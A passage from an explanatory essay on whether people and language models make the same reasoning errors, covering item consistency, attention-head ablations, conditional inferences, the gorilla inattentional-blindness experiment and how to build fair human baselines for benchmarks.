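| Coffee on the table, Ali turns on the stove | 79% | Stew on the table, Ali turns on the stove | Under 1% |

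The last row comes from a follow-up in which only the object changed. Almost nobody got the stew question right, though these people presumably know that a stove doesn't heat food on a table. If the coffee and stew questions formed an item group, people's all-correct consistency would therefore be below 1%, compared with an independence baseline of 16% at their average accuracy of about 40%.

They may have assumed that the story mentions the stove because it matters, and concluded that Ali was heating the stew. That is a reasonable way to read a story, but the conclusion is wrong according to the answer key.

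People's errors were partly systematic. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group (reported as 70 people in one part of the paper and 49 in another) and repeated the questions that each person had got wrong. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. They also report that people were much more likely to make an error on a question they had already missed, but this comparison also requires repeating questions they had answered correctly, which the paper doesn't describe.

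### Whether similar errors have the same cause

The questions that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models. Studdiford and Lupyan explain this by saying that both rely on pattern matching, responding to the whole situation, including its particular objects, instead of applying an abstract rule. A rule about heat would apply equally to coffee and stew, whereas a stew and a stove together suggest cooking.

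To test this in the models, the researchers examined attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Some responded mainly to the object in a question, such as a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to the relation that decides the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the object heads made a model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

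But people and models can make similar errors for different reasons. A person may choose "warmer" after imagining Ali cooking, while a model may choose it because "stew" and "stove" often appear near "warmer" in its training text. Models learn from what people write, so they could reproduce people's usual answers without arriving at them in the same way. The researchers could switch off parts of a model but had no comparable evidence about people.

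The evidence about models is also ambiguous. Switching off the object-sensitive heads lowered the models' accuracy as well as their resemblance to people, so some of the lost resemblance may reflect general damage. These heads tend to be in early layers, where damage can affect everything that follows. Switching off random heads in the same layers would be a better comparison.

Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that inconsistent answers don't rule out an underlying ability. A person who gets a question wrong may have the right abstract knowledge but fail to apply it, and can often see the mistake on reflection. The same could be true of a model.

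### A promise about a lawn and a pizza in the oven

People and models differ more on questions about what a speaker means. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 313 people with 25 models on "if" sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

In one item, Mary said Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and Paul hasn't mowed it. Did he get the €50? Most people say no, although Mary's words strictly leave this open. In another, John isn't hungry and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." Is there pizza in the oven? The expected answer is yes, because the pizza doesn't depend on John's appetite. In the control items the condition is true, so the reader doesn't need to make this kind of inference.

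People and models did about equally well on the controls. On the items that required an inference, the models' accuracy fell sharply, while people's stayed fairly stable overall. But people gave the expected answer to more than 88% of the items like the lawn one and only 57% of those like the pizza one, so their all-correct consistency on pairs with one item of each kind could be at most 57%.

The models mostly applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve followed strict logic, and eight treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 70B, in the second group, was right on 97.2% of the items like the lawn and 16.7% of those like the pizza. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the first group, was right on 11.1% and 2.8% respectively. Its all-correct consistency on such pairs could therefore be at most 2.8%, even though it followed a consistent rule.

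The researchers counted the usual human reading as correct, so they marked a model wrong if it said Mary's promise doesn't settle whether Paul got the money. The comparison also favors people because the researchers excluded anyone who missed more than three of nine simple filler questions but kept DistilBERT, a small older model with an accuracy of zero. They tested the models in late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

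### How much people read into a text

People also differ from models, and from each other, in how much they infer from a text. De Santis and colleagues had models generate statements that might follow from each of 30 sentences, half about social situations and half shorter and more factual. Both models and people judged whether the statements were justified.

On the social sentences, Mistral Large 2 rejected 22.5% of its own candidate statements, while the majority of people rejected 7.0% of them. On the factual sentences, the figures were 14.8% and 10.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People rejected 1.5% of GPT-4o mini's statements on the social sentences and 14.9% on the factual ones.

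People seemed to demand more evidence when a text gave them less information. But 205 students judged the social sentences and 75 paid online workers judged the factual ones, so the workers may just have been stricter.

On questions about the order of events, the models answered that there was no clear relation in about a third of cases, while the majority of people chose this answer in 6.7% of cases on the social sentences and never on the factual ones.

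When people classified statements as stated, inferable or wrong, about 80 to 83% of their answers matched the majority's. A typical person would therefore score a little over 80% on a benchmark that used the majority's view as its answer key. If their disagreements were spread at random, that person would get every item right in only about half of the groups of three.

### The gorilla experiment

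Cai and colleagues took the idea of inattentional blindness from a well-known experiment on what people fail to see, reported in *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999). Viewers watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, kept separate counts of bounce passes and passes through the air. Partway through, either a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an open umbrella walked through the players for five seconds.

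The researchers tested 228 people and analyzed the results of 192, with 12 in each of 16 versions of the experiment. Overall, 46% failed to notice the gorilla or the woman. The share who noticed depended on the video and the task:

| Comparison | Noticed |
|---|---|
| Woman with umbrella or gorilla | 65% or 44% |
| Easy count or hard count | 64% or 45% |
| Ordinary video or see-through figures | 67% or 42% |
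| Black gorilla, while watching the black team or the white team | 58% or 27% |

In an extra test, the gorilla stopped in the middle, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and only half of the 12 viewers noticed it.

Every viewer in these tests had passes to count, so the results alone don't establish that counting caused the oversight. The missing comparison comes from earlier work by Ulric Neisser and colleagues, which Simons and Chabris describe. Only 6 of 28 people who followed one team's passes noticed a woman with an umbrella, but people who just watched the video always did. Psychologists measure inattentional blindness as the difference:

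inattentional blindness = share who notice with full attention − share who notice during another task

In Neisser's case this is 100% − 21%, or 79 percentage points.

### What the analogy to models needs

To apply this measure to a model, a researcher has to show that the model would have used the clue if it hadn't had a competing task. The experiments described earlier differ in how well they meet this condition:

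| Experiment | Comparison without the competing task |
|---|---|
| Shin's radiology descriptions | Yes, the same cases with an open instruction |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Partly, a direct question about the flaw |
| Cai and colleagues' four versions of MixRea | Only as averages, not for each item |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues' CORE-100 | No, but one version states the requirement |
| Wunderlich's car wash test | No |

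Shin's experiment comes closest. The last two can show that a model makes an error or that stating the requirement helps, but not that another task drew its attention away.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* shows why the comparison needs care. OpenAI's o3 did far better when asked directly about a flaw, but the direct questions had yes-or-no answers, and always answering "no" would have scored 54%. GPT-4o scored 28.7% on contradictions when asked about them directly and 32.4% when it had to raise them itself, so its failures on contradictions aren't evidence of inattention.

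In another version, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o's written reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 17.7%. The model had therefore detected many of the flaws it didn't report.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* attributes the car wash error to a different cause, salience bias, meaning that the conspicuous "50 meters" overrides the unstated need for the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how the distance influenced answers by hiding it, replacing it with neutral words or contradicting it. All seven models shifted toward driving each time, though the size of the shift depended heavily on the replacement.

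This supports the idea that the distance favors walking, but not that the models overlook the car, because needing the car still shifted every model toward driving in the distance experiment.

The video differs from a written question because viewers saw the gorilla once, for a few seconds, while a model can use the whole text throughout its answer. The gorilla also had no bearing on the number of passes, whereas the right ending depends on the crows in Cindy's garden.

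### What a fair human baseline requires

Many benchmarks have no human scores. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and found human scores for 49. Only one of the reports stated a time limit for the people who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for researchers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests.

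To compare people's consistency rate with the models', people should answer the same items with the same options, and a group of items should count only if every answer in it is correct. The same person has to answer every item in a group, because averaging different people's scores on separate items doesn't show how often one person gets a whole group right.

This creates a practical problem because people remember what they have read. A model can answer each item in a fresh conversation, but a person who sees the couch and then the lamp may realize what the test is about. CORE-100 avoided this by never showing a rater two versions of the same scenario, so its ratings can't measure any individual's all-correct consistency. Researchers could instead spread each group's items over several sessions and mix them with unrelated questions.

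They should also report individual scores alongside majority votes, which are the basis of the human scores on *Possible Stories*. The difference can be large. If people are right 80% of the time and make errors independently, the majority vote of three people is right 90% of the time. On groups of three items, the expected consistency is 51% for one person and 72% for the majority vote.

If a model answers each question once, its score is better compared with an individual person's score than with a panel's. A majority vote over several runs of one model isn't equivalent to a panel's vote, because the runs may share a misunderstanding that different people wouldn't.

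The human baseline should come from people whose answers were not used to select the items. The CORE-100 raters' scores are biased upward because their answers were used this way. If new readers disagree with the answer key on some items, researchers should report those items rather than remove them only from the human results.

For MixRea, researchers could choose 200 of the 673 stories at random and have five new readers answer every question about each story, which would take about 3,300 answers. The 95% margin of error for the consistency of the readers' majority answers would be at most about seven percentage points. The researchers would then need to score the models on the same 200 stories.
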